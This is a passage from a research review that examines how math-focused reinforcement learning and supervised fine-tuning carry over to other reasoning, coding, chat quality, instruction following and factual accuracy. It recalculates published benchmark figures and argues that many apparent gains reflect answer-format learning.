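The paper prints 79.6 and 68.6 for the first row. The 68.6 may be a copying error, since it is also the SFT model's ACPBench score. With the recalculated values, SFT is slightly ahead of reinforcement learning on other reasoning, and ACPBench accounts for nearly all of both figures. The paper also gives the RL model's average on the four other-reasoning benchmarks as 60.0, but the listed scores average 51.0.

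Low starting scores in mathematics distort the index in the opposite direction, because the index divides by the relative gain in mathematics, which the two AIME papers make very large. Leaving out both AIME papers as well as ACPBench brings the index for other reasoning back up from 15 to 79. Because the index varies this much, it is of little use for measuring how much of the improvement carried over.

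The index can also be high because a model hardly improved at mathematics. Huan and colleagues trained a third copy by SFT on solutions written without the thinking mode. It gained an average of only 4.6 points in mathematics, and its index for other reasoning was 741.5, the highest in the study.

The same problem affects the audit. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning lost an average of a tenth of a point on four non-reasoning tasks, but its index for them is 104.5, which suggests that it improved at them as much as at mathematics. Its CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3 per cent and its HaluEval score from 1.1 to 2.1, while its other two scores fell. The Llama model's index of 76.1 likewise comes from a rise on CoQA from 0.2 to 0.7, though its average score did not change.

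Gains in percentage points are easier to interpret than the published index. With ACPBench excluded, the 14-billion-parameter RL model gained 9.5 points on other reasoning, about 36 per cent of its 26.2-point gain in mathematics. That is substantial transfer, though much less than the index suggests. The RL model's gains on non-reasoning tasks were small, except on CoQA. The damage from SFT appears with either measure.

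### Missing skill or missing format

Setting ACPBench and CoQA aside makes sense only if their low starting scores reflect something other than a lack of skill. That seems likely for ACPBench. Huan and colleagues used its multiple-choice questions, and guessing among four options would get about 25 per cent right. The base model got 10.7 per cent, so it must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. All three trained copies scored between 65 and 69 per cent, including the one that had learned little mathematics. The gain probably includes some real planning ability, but there is no way to tell how much.

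On CoQA, the released Qwen3-14B scores 2.6 per cent in thinking mode and 44.1 per cent with thinking turned off. The parameters are the same in both modes, so the difference must come from how the model writes its answers. The RL model's rise from 10.0 to 28.2 is well within that range. Turning thinking off also raises HaluEval from 5.5 to 70.7 and IFEval from 42.9 to 90.5, which suggests that some of the SFT model's losses also come from its style of answering. Style may still be relevant, because IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions, and a model that buries its answer in pages of working may not be following them.

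*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) also reports a low starting score. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and tested it on MATH-500. The score rose from 13 to 55 per cent after SFT and to 65 per cent after reinforcement learning. According to the paper, the base model scored so low largely because it ignored the answer template, which SFT taught it to use. The 10-point gain from reinforcement learning is therefore better evidence of transfer than the 42-point gain from SFT.

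Even a model's starting score can vary between laboratories. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also tested Qwen3-14B-Base. They measured 77.8 per cent on MATH-500 and 54.7 per cent on HaluEval, while Huan and colleagues measured 60.4 and 35.7. The 19-point difference on HaluEval is almost four times the gain that Huan and colleagues found from reinforcement learning.

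### Does reinforcement learning transfer better than imitation?

To explain why SFT did more damage, Huan and colleagues measured how much training had changed each model. One measure uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a model's internal activations vary most. They projected the activations onto two such directions, averaged the results over the layers, and calculated the distance between that average and the base model's.

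| Model | Shift on maths | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| After RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| After SFT, thinking | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| After SFT, no thinking | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |

The RL model shifted least in every group. But on non-reasoning tasks it shifted almost as much as the SFT model trained on thinking, even though the RL model gained 7.6 points and the SFT model lost 24.5. So the size of the shift doesn't explain the difference in performance.

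They also compared the models' outputs using KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to the next token and grows as those probabilities diverge. For the RL model, the divergence from the base model was 0.084 on MATH-500 and 0.019 on IFEval. For the SFT model trained without thinking, it was 0.372 and 0.283. The RL model stayed close to the base model even though the researchers had turned off the usual penalty for diverging from it. A likely reason is that GRPO trains a model on its own responses, while SFT trains it to imitate another model's.

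One example shows that the change went beyond scoring. When asked to repeat a request and then write a resignation email, the RL model did both, while the SFT model discussed the instructions at length, including more than 3,000 tokens of repetition. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better than SFT did, but brought only limited gains outside mathematics. A model can stay close to its starting point without getting better at anything new, so closeness is better evidence of keeping old skills than of transferring new ones.

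Two studies from 2026 suggest that the comparison was unfair to SFT. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 worked solutions to mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, the model showed a large gain in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere, much as Huan and colleagues had found. Ren and colleagues then continued for eight passes, whereas Huan and colleagues had stopped after one and a half. Many scores fell early in training and later recovered, and by the end LiveCodeBench had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 per cent, GPQA-Diamond from 44.1 to 63.3, and IFEval from 64.2 to 68.9. The longer training also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests.

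The two methods also learned from very different amounts of text. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, GRPO ran for 140 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 responses per problem, for a total of about 1.1 million responses. The SFT copy had at most 47,000 solutions. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, tested whether this matters by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with different amounts of SFT data. With one correct solution per problem, SFT matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on twelve other benchmarks. With 39,000 correct solutions, the number that reinforcement learning had produced, SFT nearly matched it. When about 98,000 incorrect solutions were added, to match the total number of responses, SFT performed as well as reinforcement learning. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when 90 per cent of the solutions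 came from the RL-trained model and 10 per cent from a stronger model.

Much of the transfer in this study may also have come from learning the format. Reinforcement learning raised the average on the twelve benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8, and three benchmarks account for 7.9 of those 10 points. MMLU-Pro rose from 9.2 to 45.7, and the other two started at 10.9 and 23.3. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, so its starting score of 9.2 per cent is about what guessing would give.

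Reinforcement learning does less damage than brief SFT on another model's solutions, but SFT can transfer about as well with enough suitable data and training. It is therefore too simple to say that reinforcement learning generalises while SFT memorises. Transfer from mathematics may depend less on whether training uses a verifier's reward than on the variety of solutions the model learns from.

### Training on one subject at a time

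Mathematics could be an unusually good or bad subject to train on, so several studies have trained copies of one model on different subjects. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of problem at a time and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic tasks raised the model's algebra score from 23.8 to 52.9 per cent and its geometry score from 0.8 to 23.2 per cent.

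Training on games raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, although the model hardly learned to play. In a separate run that left one game out of training, the score on that game rose only from 0 to 3.3 per cent, so the algebra gain probably didn't come from skill at games. The reward included a bonus for correct formatting, worth a fifth as much as a correct answer. Training with only that bonus would show how much of the gain came from it.

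Gains were smaller on tests outside the library. Training on the library's mathematics tasks raised the Qwen model's score on MATH by 9.7 points and a Llama model's by 1.1 (each score has a standard error of about 0.7). Both models gained 0.5 points on GSM8K, well within the margin of error.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code or puzzles. Training the base version on mathematics raised its score on one coding benchmark, HumanEval, by 11.9 points and lowered its score on another, MBPP, by 25.6. Training it on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, lowered its HumanEval score from 70.1 to 23.8 per cent. When they combined Countdown with ordinary mathematics problems, the score was 66.5 per cent. If training on Countdown alone had removed the model's ability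 to program, such a small change in the data would be unlikely to preserve it, so the low score probably reflects a change in how the model presented its code.

Code training also affected the two versions differently, lowering the base version's MATH-500 score by 5.6 points but raising the instruction-tuned version's by 3.0. Li and colleagues found inconsistent formats in the base version's outputs that prevented the scoring program from extracting answers. On zebra puzzles, which ask who owns what given a list of clues, code training raised the base version's score from 0.3 to 31.2 per cent. The instruction-tuned version had scored 31.5 per cent before any of this training, so the base version may only have learned to present answers it could already work out.

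*When Domains Interact*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on four subjects, using 5,000 problems for each. Training on any of the four raised the model's MATH-500 score by at least 18 points. Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, raised it by 24.2 points, almost as much as the 25.7 from training on mathematics. But training on mathematics raised the knights-and-knaves score by only 9.0 points, while training on the puzzles raised it by 76.6.

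The science gains are weak evidence that the model learned any science. It started at between 8 and 11 per cent on GPQA, a four-option test on which guessing would give 25 per cent. It reached 19.6 per cent after training on mathematics and 21.5 per cent after training on logic, both still below chance. The model may simply have given a readable answer more often.

The study also tested whether the order of training matters. Training on science alone gave 38.3 per cent on GPQA. Further training on mathematics lowered the model's score to 25.4, close to chance, but training on mathematics first and science second gave 40.8. So training on mathematics can undo what a model gained from other training, at least on this test. Smaller differences are hard to interpret, because the same mathematics-only training ends at 66.3 per cent on MATH-500 in one experiment and 82.8 in another. The lower figure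 comes from scores logged during training, which may partly explain the gap.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, using Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in six subjects. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one subject at a time. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training on other subjects. Scores in logic, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables mostly rose only after training on the same subject. Training on other subjects raised scores more on easy benchmarks such as MATH-500 than on hard ones such as AIME 2024.

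To limit the effect of format, Cheng and colleagues continued each run until its scores levelled off and checked that the larger model, which follows instructions better from the start, showed the same pattern. But they chose the checkpoint with the best average score across the test subjects, which makes transfer look somewhat better than if they had chosen the one with the best mathematics score.

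*Transferability for General Reasoning*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), repeated the comparison on small models with 1,000 problems per subject, most of them from Guru. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. Mathematics was among the subjects that helped the others least.

The table lists the main effects. The Guru row compares two kinds of mathematics training, so its "before" score comes from training on problems of mixed difficulty.

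| Trained on | Tested on | Before and after (%) | Change (points) | Study and model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Code (HumanEval) | 70.1, 82.0 | +11.9 | Li and colleagues, 7B base |
| Maths | Code (MBPP) | 64.8, 39.2 | −25.6 | Li and colleagues, 7B base |
| Hard maths only | Code (HumanEval) | 82.3, 73.1 | −9.2 | Cheng and colleagues, 7B base |
| Maths | Science (GPQA) | 10.7, 19.6 | +9.0 | *When Domains Interact*, 4B base |
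| Maths | Logic (knights and knaves) | 17.9, 26.7 | +8.9 | Li and colleagues, 7B base |
| Maths | Logic (knights and knaves) | 21.3, 30.3 | +9.0 | *When Domains Interact*, 4B base |
| Maths | Zebra puzzles | 0.3, 21.5 | +21.2 | Li and colleagues, 7B base |
| Maths | Mixed puzzles | 2.1, 5.9 | +3.8 | *When Domains Interact*, 4B base |
| Maths | Simulation | not listed | +5.0 | *Transferability for General Reasoning*, small models |
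| Code | Maths (MATH-500) | 56.4, 50.8 | −5.6 | Li and colleagues, 7B base |
| Code | Maths (MATH-500) | 69.0, 72.0 | +3.0 | Li and colleagues, 7B instruct |
| Code | Logic (knights and knaves) | 17.9, 13.9 | −4.0 | Li and colleagues, 7B base |
| Code | Logic (knights and knaves) | 10.1, 17.6 | +7.4 | Li and colleagues, 7B instruct |
| Science | Maths (MATH-500) | 41.8, 62.6 | +20.8 | *When Domains Interact*, 4B base |
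| Science | Logic (knights and knaves) | 22.3, 25.9 | +3.6 | *When Domains Interact*, 4B base |
| Logic | Maths (MATH-500) | 36.4, 60.6 | +24.2 | *When Domains Interact*, 4B base |
| Logic | Maths (MATH-500) | 56.4, 68.4 | +12.0 | Li and colleagues, 7B base |
| Logic | Science (GPQA) | 8.1, 21.5 | +13.4 | *When Domains Interact*, 4B base |
| Mixed puzzles | Maths (MATH-500) | 40.2, 58.4 | +18.2 | *When Domains Interact*, 4B base |
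| Mixed puzzles | Science (GPQA) | 10.7, 29.2 | +18.5 | *When Domains Interact*, 4B base |
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8, 52.9 | +29.1 | Stojanovski and colleagues, 3B instruct |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8, 45.6 | +21.8 | Stojanovski and colleagues, 3B instruct |
| Algebra | Abstract grid puzzles (ARC) | 6.5, 4.2 | −2.3 | Stojanovski and colleagues, 3B instruct |
| Tables | Simulation | not listed | +14.6 | *Transferability for General Reasoning*, small models |

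### Why mathematics gains from everything

The studies agree most closely that Qwen models' mathematics scores rise after training on almost any subject. Cheng and colleagues and *When Domains Interact* both suggest that this is because Qwen's original training included a lot of mathematics, which any later training can bring out. The experiments with useless rewards support this explanation, since random rewards raised another Qwen model's MATH-500 score about as much as training on science or puzzles did in these studies. A 20-point rise in mathematics after training on puzzles is therefore weak evidence that the model learned any mathematics from the puzzles.

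In *When Domains Interact*, training on other subjects helped much less with logic puzzles than with maths. It produced 5 to 17 per cent of the gain on knights-and-knaves puzzles that came from training on those puzzles. The equivalent figures for MATH-500 were 71 to 94 per cent. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is more likely to teach new skills in subjects that are rare in the original training data. Their models trained on all six subjects also solved zebra puzzles that the base models did not solve despite many attempts.

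The choice of tests could produce the same pattern. The logic model was trained and tested on knights-and-knaves puzzles from the same collection, while the mathematics model was trained on one set of problems and tested on another. Practice on the same type of puzzle gives the logic model an advantage that the mathematics model didn't have, which makes training on other subjects look less useful for logic. Testing on a different kind of logic puzzle would make the comparison fairer.

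### Why the results for code conflict

Li and colleagues found that mathematics training usually harmed coding, but other researchers report the opposite. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics alone, and their LiveCodeBench scores rose too. Later training on code hardly affected their mathematics performance. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that mathematics-only training let models solve some coding problems they had not solved before, and that the trained models kept their advantage when each model had many attempts.

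Differences between the starting models probably explain much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues found the largest losses in a base model, while the *AceReason-Nemotron* models had already learned to write long solutions by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Models with that training are less likely to gain or lose points just because their answer format changes. The *AceReason-Nemotron* results are therefore better evidence of real transfer from mathematics to code than large changes in a base model's score.

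Researchers disagree about what transfers. According to *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025), the original *AceReason-Nemotron* paper attributes transfer to the mathematical content of many coding problems. *Stabilizing Knowledge* found that training on either mathematics or code improved results on the other, and argues that reinforcement learning mainly helps models combine abilities they already have, through habits such as planning and checking. Ren and colleagues' experiments with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) give some support to this view. Fine-tuning Qwen3-14B-Base on solutions to Countdown, which involves only simple arithmetic, raised its LiveCodeBench score from 37.5 to 43.8 and its GPQA-Diamond score from 44.1 to 53.0, presumably because the solutions contained useful examples of trying something, checking it and starting again.

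Training on mathematics also seems to help with code more than training on code helps with mathematics. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that training on mathematics alone generalised well, while training on code alone gave the best coding results but worse results in mathematics and science. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models trained to pick the best of several mathematical solutions got better at choosing between programs, but training on programs helped little with mathematics. The paper suggests that tests of programs are a noisier reward, since a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests.

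This is hard to reconcile with the low ranking of mathematics in *Transferability for General Reasoning*. That study also compared gradients, the directions in which each subject's training pushes the model's parameters. For a small step of size η,

change in loss on subject B ≈ −η × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

where the dot is the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A step that helps with A then also lowers the loss on B. The gradients for mathematics and code agreed only weakly with those of other subjects, and least of all with each other. But the approximation holds only for a single small step, and the paper measured it in small models that started without the long reasoning solutions used to prepare the *AceReason-Nemotron* models. Small disagreements at each step don't rule out a benefit after hundreds of steps in a different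 model.

Longer or narrower training can also turn a gain into a loss. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tested a model every 100 steps as it trained on mathematics. After the first 100, it had gained 1.7 points on mathematics and lost 0.3 elsewhere, and the difference grew until around the end of the first pass through the data, then levelled off. Cheng and colleagues found that training only on harder mathematics problems raised AIME 2024 scores by 5.9 points compared with training on mixed problems, but lowered HumanEval scores by 9.2, which fell after about 100 steps. A developer who chose the data and the stopping point to maximise an AIME score could therefore make the model worse at simple programming without noticing.

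### Larger models and mixed training

The largest model in these single-subject comparisons, Cheng and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, showed much the same pattern as their 7-billion-parameter model, though it also improved modestly on questions about tables after training on other subjects. Ren and colleagues' SFT experiments suggest that transfer depends on how capable the model already is. After training on the same mathematics solutions, stronger models improved in many subjects, while weaker ones gained little and mainly wrote longer answers. If this also holds for reinforcement learning, results from models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters may understate transfer in the much larger models that leading companies sell. However, larger models tend to follow answer formats from the start, so they have less to gain from learning them.

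A developer can avoid relying on transfer by training on several subjects together. In both studies that use Guru data, mixed training did about as well as training on the tested subject alone, or better. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted curves of benchmark scores against the logarithm of the amount of training. On LiveCodeBench, the slope was 1.64 for training on mathematics alone and 2.63 for training on mathematics and code together. The mixture also had steeper slopes on MATH-500, both AIME exams and ACPBench.

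Training on a mixture of subjects makes it harder to use another subject as an audit test, because a gain there may come directly from training on that subject. To find out whether the mathematics training had a wider effect, researchers would need to compare the model with a copy trained on everything except mathematics, or test it on a subject missing from the mixture.

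## From checkable answers to open-ended requests

The single-subject experiments tested models on questions that a program could grade. Many requests people send to a chatbot can't be graded this way. A teacher who wants help planning a science project can get a good or poor response, but there is no stored answer to compare it with. If training on checkable problems also improves responses like these, its benefits extend beyond the kind of work that a program can grade.

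### Varying the prompts and the reward

Training a model on mathematics with a verifier differs from training it on conversation with a reward model in both the prompts used and the behavior rewarded. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Shangjian Yin and colleagues varied the two separately. In each run, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 15 passes through 5,000 prompts using PPO, an algorithm that trains a second network to predict the reward.

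The prompts came from three pools. "Math" contains competition problems from MATH, "Web" contains questions from many subjects, mostly scientific and technical, and "Chat" contains open-ended requests. A verifier provided the reward in the runs labelled RLVR, and a reward model provided it in those labelled RM. Math-RLVR and Math-RM therefore differed only in the reward, and Math-RM and Chat-RM differed only in the prompts.

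Two benchmarks measured open-ended quality. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model (Qwen2-72B-Instruct) compares the model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rate is corrected for response length. Arena-Hard works similarly, but it uses 500 prompts and an older version of GPT-4 for comparison.

| Run | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2024–26 (%) | HumanEval, code (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
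|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math-RLVR | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web-RLVR | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Math-RM | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web-RM | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half Math-RLVR, half Chat-RM | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Half Math-RM, half Chat-RM | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
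| Chat-RM | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The gains from training on mathematics extended to other tasks. Training on mathematics with a verifier (Math-RLVR) raised the coding score by 24.4 points, although the prompts included almost no programming. It also raised the AlpacaEval score from 4.3 to 29.9, but training on chat (Chat-RM) raised it to 61.2. Math-RLVR's gain was therefore 45 per cent of Chat-RM's on AlpacaEval, and 71 per cent on Arena-Hard (37.7 points compared with 52.9).

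In the other direction, Chat-RM gained nearly as much on MATH-500 as Math-RLVR did (7.6 points against 8.2), although only 4.4 per cent of Chat-RM's prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. On the harder AIME problems, it gained 4.0 points against 6.6. Reinforcement learning on almost any subject tends to raise Qwen models' mathematics scores, so this is weak evidence that training on conversation improves mathematical ability. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) found a smaller effect in a model from another family, Command R7B. Training it only on instruction-following prompts, with checklists as the reward, raised its MATH-500 score by 2.0 to 2.6 points.

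Yin and colleagues conclude that open-ended gains require a reward model, but their results suggest that the prompts matter at least as much. On the mathematics problems, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval. Keeping the reward model and replacing the mathematics problems with chat prompts added another 26.9. Replacing the verifier made more difference on the Web questions, where it added 12.7 points, presumably because responses to those questions can differ more in quality.

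No run used chat prompts with a verifier, because those prompts have no reference answers. A developer who chooses a verifier therefore excludes most of the requests people make from training, and in this experiment that restriction seems to have done more harm than grading only the answer. The restriction resembles what Koretz calls reallocation. More checkable data did not help either. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group trained on 230,000 questions like those in the Web pool, scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, about the same as Math-RLVR.

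Further training on mathematics can also undo some of what a model learned from chat. After a second round of training with Math-RLVR, the finished Chat-RM model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Its Arena-Hard score hardly changed, so the loss may be specific to one kind of request or to how AlpacaEval corrects for length.

### Learning to answer at all

A base model has learned to continue text, and it often answers requests badly for reasons that have little to do with the quality of its ideas. On Arena-Hard, for example, 25.6 per cent of the base model's responses ran to the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2 per cent after Math-RLVR.

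For a rough estimate of this effect, suppose every response that hit the limit lost its comparison. The untrained model's win rate on the others would then be 26.5 ÷ 0.744, or 35.6 per cent. If training had taught it only to stop, so that 96.8 per cent of its responses ended normally, its overall win rate would have been 0.968 × 35.6, or about 34.5 per cent. That is 8 points higher than before training, about a fifth of the 37.7 points it gained. Hitting the limit is only one way of failing to answer, so the full effect is probably larger.

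The timing of the gains also suggests that format played a large part. After one pass through the mathematics problems, the model scored 7.3 per cent on HumanEval, far below its starting score, and 3.0 on AlpacaEval. After five passes, it scored 81.1 and 27.2. The remaining ten passes added only 2.7 points on AlpacaEval, whereas Chat-RM rose from 42.4 to 61.2 over those passes. Yin and colleagues attribute the scores after one pass mostly to how quickly each run learned the response format.

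They argue that the gains in mathematics, at least, reflect better reasoning. They had a language model sort the wrong answers on MATH-500 into those with sound reasoning in the wrong format and those with faulty reasoning. Before training, format errors made up 1.8 per cent of all responses and reasoning errors 26.6 per cent. These fell to 0.6 and 19.6 per cent after Math-RLVR, and to 0.8 and 20.0 per cent after Chat-RM. However, the researchers also counted a response as a reasoning error if it kept repeating the same phrase or merely restated the problem, and a model can stop doing this without getting better at mathematics. The published figures don't count these responses separately, so they can show an improvement in reasoning of at most seven percentage points.

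The experiment is a better test when it starts with a model that already answers requests. The researchers repeated it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which its developer had trained to follow instructions, and with a larger Qwen base model. The table compares the gains from Math-RLVR and Chat-RM.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval gain, Math-RLVR | AlpacaEval gain, Chat-RM | Share (%) | Arena-Hard gain, Math-RLVR | Arena-Hard gain, Chat-RM | Share (%) |
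|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.6 | 56.9 | 45 | 37.7 | 52.9 | 71 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 21.4 | 49.4 | 43 | 23.4 | 39.5 | 59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.5 | 14.3 | 17 | 1.2 | 19.9 | 6 |

The share is much smaller for Llama, as one would expect if most of the carryover to conversation in the Qwen models came from learning to answer. But Llama also learned less from the mathematics training, gaining 3.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.8 on HumanEval, so it had little improvement to carry over. Testing a stronger instruction-tuned model with more to gain from mathematics training would better separate these explanations.

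Other studies of base models also found that mathematics training produced a large part of the open-ended gain. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Base on 10,000 mathematics problems. The model's average on five open-ended benchmarks rose from 9.6 to 22.6, which was 60 per cent of the gain from training on 10,000 open-ended requests, which raised it to 31.1. Random rewards on the open-ended requests raised the average only to 11.0. This result rules out an effect like the one that raised Qwen2.5-Math's scores on MATH-500, but a model may still need a real reward of some kind to learn how to finish an answer.

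Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, conclude more pessimistically that reasoning learned from checkable problems does not generalise well to conversation and creative writing. They used a reward model to score responses that their models wrote after private reasoning, and these models beat several mathematics-trained models by wide margins on such tasks. In their results, however, one mathematics-trained model made most of the same gains over the base model, Qwen2.5-7B. On a creative-writing benchmark scored out of 100, the base model scored 39.1, a version that another group had trained on mathematics scored 53.2, and the version that Bhaskar and colleagues trained directly from the same base model scored 54.0. On WildBench, a set of real users' requests scored from −100 to 100, the three scores were −65.8, 4.9 and 22.2.

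So mathematics training produced about 95 per cent of the gain in creative writing and 80 per cent of the gain on WildBench, though these percentages are approximate because the two groups used different training set-ups. Mathematics training therefore takes a base model a long way towards being a usable assistant. Finished models are a better comparison for users, however, and by that standard the mathematics-trained model is still well short of a good assistant. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.6 in creative writing and 46.3 on WildBench after Bhaskar and colleagues taught it to plan its responses and then trained it with the reward model.

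### Judges that share the reward model's taste

All of these experiments used a language model to judge the open-ended responses. The reward model and the judge might both give high scores to the same features, such as length and many headings, whether or not those features are useful. If so, Chat-RM's 61.2 would be inflated, and comparing Math-RLVR with it would make the verifier look worse than it is.

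Length and formatting explain little of the difference. Chat-RM wrote longer responses on AlpacaEval, with a median of 729 tokens against fewer than 450 for the models trained with a verifier. But with Arena-Hard's optional correction for length and formatting, Chat-RM still scored 77.0 and Math-RLVR 62.8, a gap of 14.2 points instead of 15.2.

Yin and colleagues also had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, score three of the models. On AlpacaEval, it gave Chat-RM 21.9 and Math-RLVR 8.9. The gap shrank from 31.3 points under the first judge to 13.0, but the order stayed the same. Gemini did not score the untrained model, so we can't calculate exactly how large Math-RLVR's gain was as a share of Chat-RM's. But a win rate can't be below zero, so the share was at most 8.9 ÷ 21.9, or 41 per cent. If the first judge had been biased toward Chat-RM, Math-RLVR's share should have risen under a more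 neutral judge. It did not rise under Gemini, though Gemini may have the same bias.

Using other reward models changed the results little, but that is weaker evidence because all three came from one family and were trained on the same preference data. Human judgments are better evidence, and Bhaskar and colleagues report that human evaluators preferred one of their models, trained with a reward model from the same developer, to a version trained without private reasoning. The evaluators also preferred it to a Llama model almost nine times as large. This suggests that such training can produce improvements that people notice.

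Training with a reward model can also cause narrowing. Bhaskar and colleagues trained one Llama model with different reward models. Training with ArmoRM, an older reward model, lowered its creative-writing score from 75.1 to 63.3. Training with a newer one raised its average on three chat benchmarks from 11.5 to 39.0 but lowered its score on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 61.1 to 47.7. The MMLU-Redux score may have fallen because the model stopped giving its answers in the expected format, not because it forgot facts. Either way, the chat scores alone would not have shown the drop.

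### Instructions that a program could have checked

Conversation is hard to grade, but many of the instructions that people add to a request, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, are easy to check. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added one to three such instructions to 420 mathematics problems. A program checks each instruction. A response must follow all of them to count as compliant, but its answer need not be correct.

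The researchers trained four Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the share of compliant responses and the average mathematics score before and after training.

| Model | Compliance before (%) | Compliance after (%) | Maths before (%) | Maths after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.0 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.0 | 10.5 | 13.6 | 28.4 |
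| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.3 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 | 7.9 | 20.7 | 32.6 |

Every model got better at mathematics and slightly worse at following instructions. Only Qwen2.5-7B's drop, from 67 compliant responses to 44, is clearly too large to be due to chance. The other models each gave between two and eight fewer compliant responses. The models also complied so rarely to begin with that their scores had little room to fall.

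The damage seems to depend on what the reward leaves out, not on what a program can check. Fu and colleagues repeated the training with a bonus, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, for putting the reasoning between the required markers. Qwen2.5-7B then followed 14.5 per cent of the sets of instructions, almost as many as before training, even though the bonus covered none of them. Its mathematics score was 24.8 instead of 28.4. Perhaps rewarding one formatting rule was enough to keep the model following others.

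They argue that reasoning and compliance with instructions trade off against each other, and that long reasoning makes a model lose track of what the user asked for. To test this, they continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, compliance rose from 17.1 to 19.0 per cent and the mathematics score fell from 36.1 to 28.7. With a limit of about 8,000, compliance fell to 14.3 and mathematics rose to 39.8. But with a limit of about 4,000, mathematics rose to 40.0 and compliance barely changed, at 16.9. There is a trade-off at the shortest and longest limits, but a developer could apparently have had nearly all of the mathematical gain with almost no loss of compliance.

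### Factual reliability

When a user asks about the world instead of a puzzle, a fluent chain of reasoning can contain false statements. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models, each with one model that had extensive reasoning training and one that did not, on three tests of factual accuracy. The reasoning models gave false answers, or misjudged which of two answers was true, much more often.

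They blame reinforcement learning that rewards only the outcome, but most of the pairs don't test that explanation. In four of the six, the reasoning model had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Only DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B had gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, and their developers had changed other parts of the training too. In their controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues found instead that reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the score on one of the same benchmarks, HaluEval, while imitation lowered it. But they used a different HaluEval task, and answer format affected the scores, so it remains unclear whether reinforcement learning is to blame.

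Li and Ng also offer the theoretical explanation that a model gets no signal to change if it always gives the same wrong answer. This is correct, and it explains why a false belief might survive training, but not why training would create new ones.

Li and Ng's remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. An automated checker compares each sentence of the reasoning with reference documents and marks it as supported, contradicted or neither. If a response has a correct answer but contains a contradicted sentence, the algorithm reverses the sign of the advantage for that sentence. For example, a contradicted sentence that would have received +1.73 under ordinary GRPO gets about −1.73. Li and Ng report fewer false statements and better mathematics scores.

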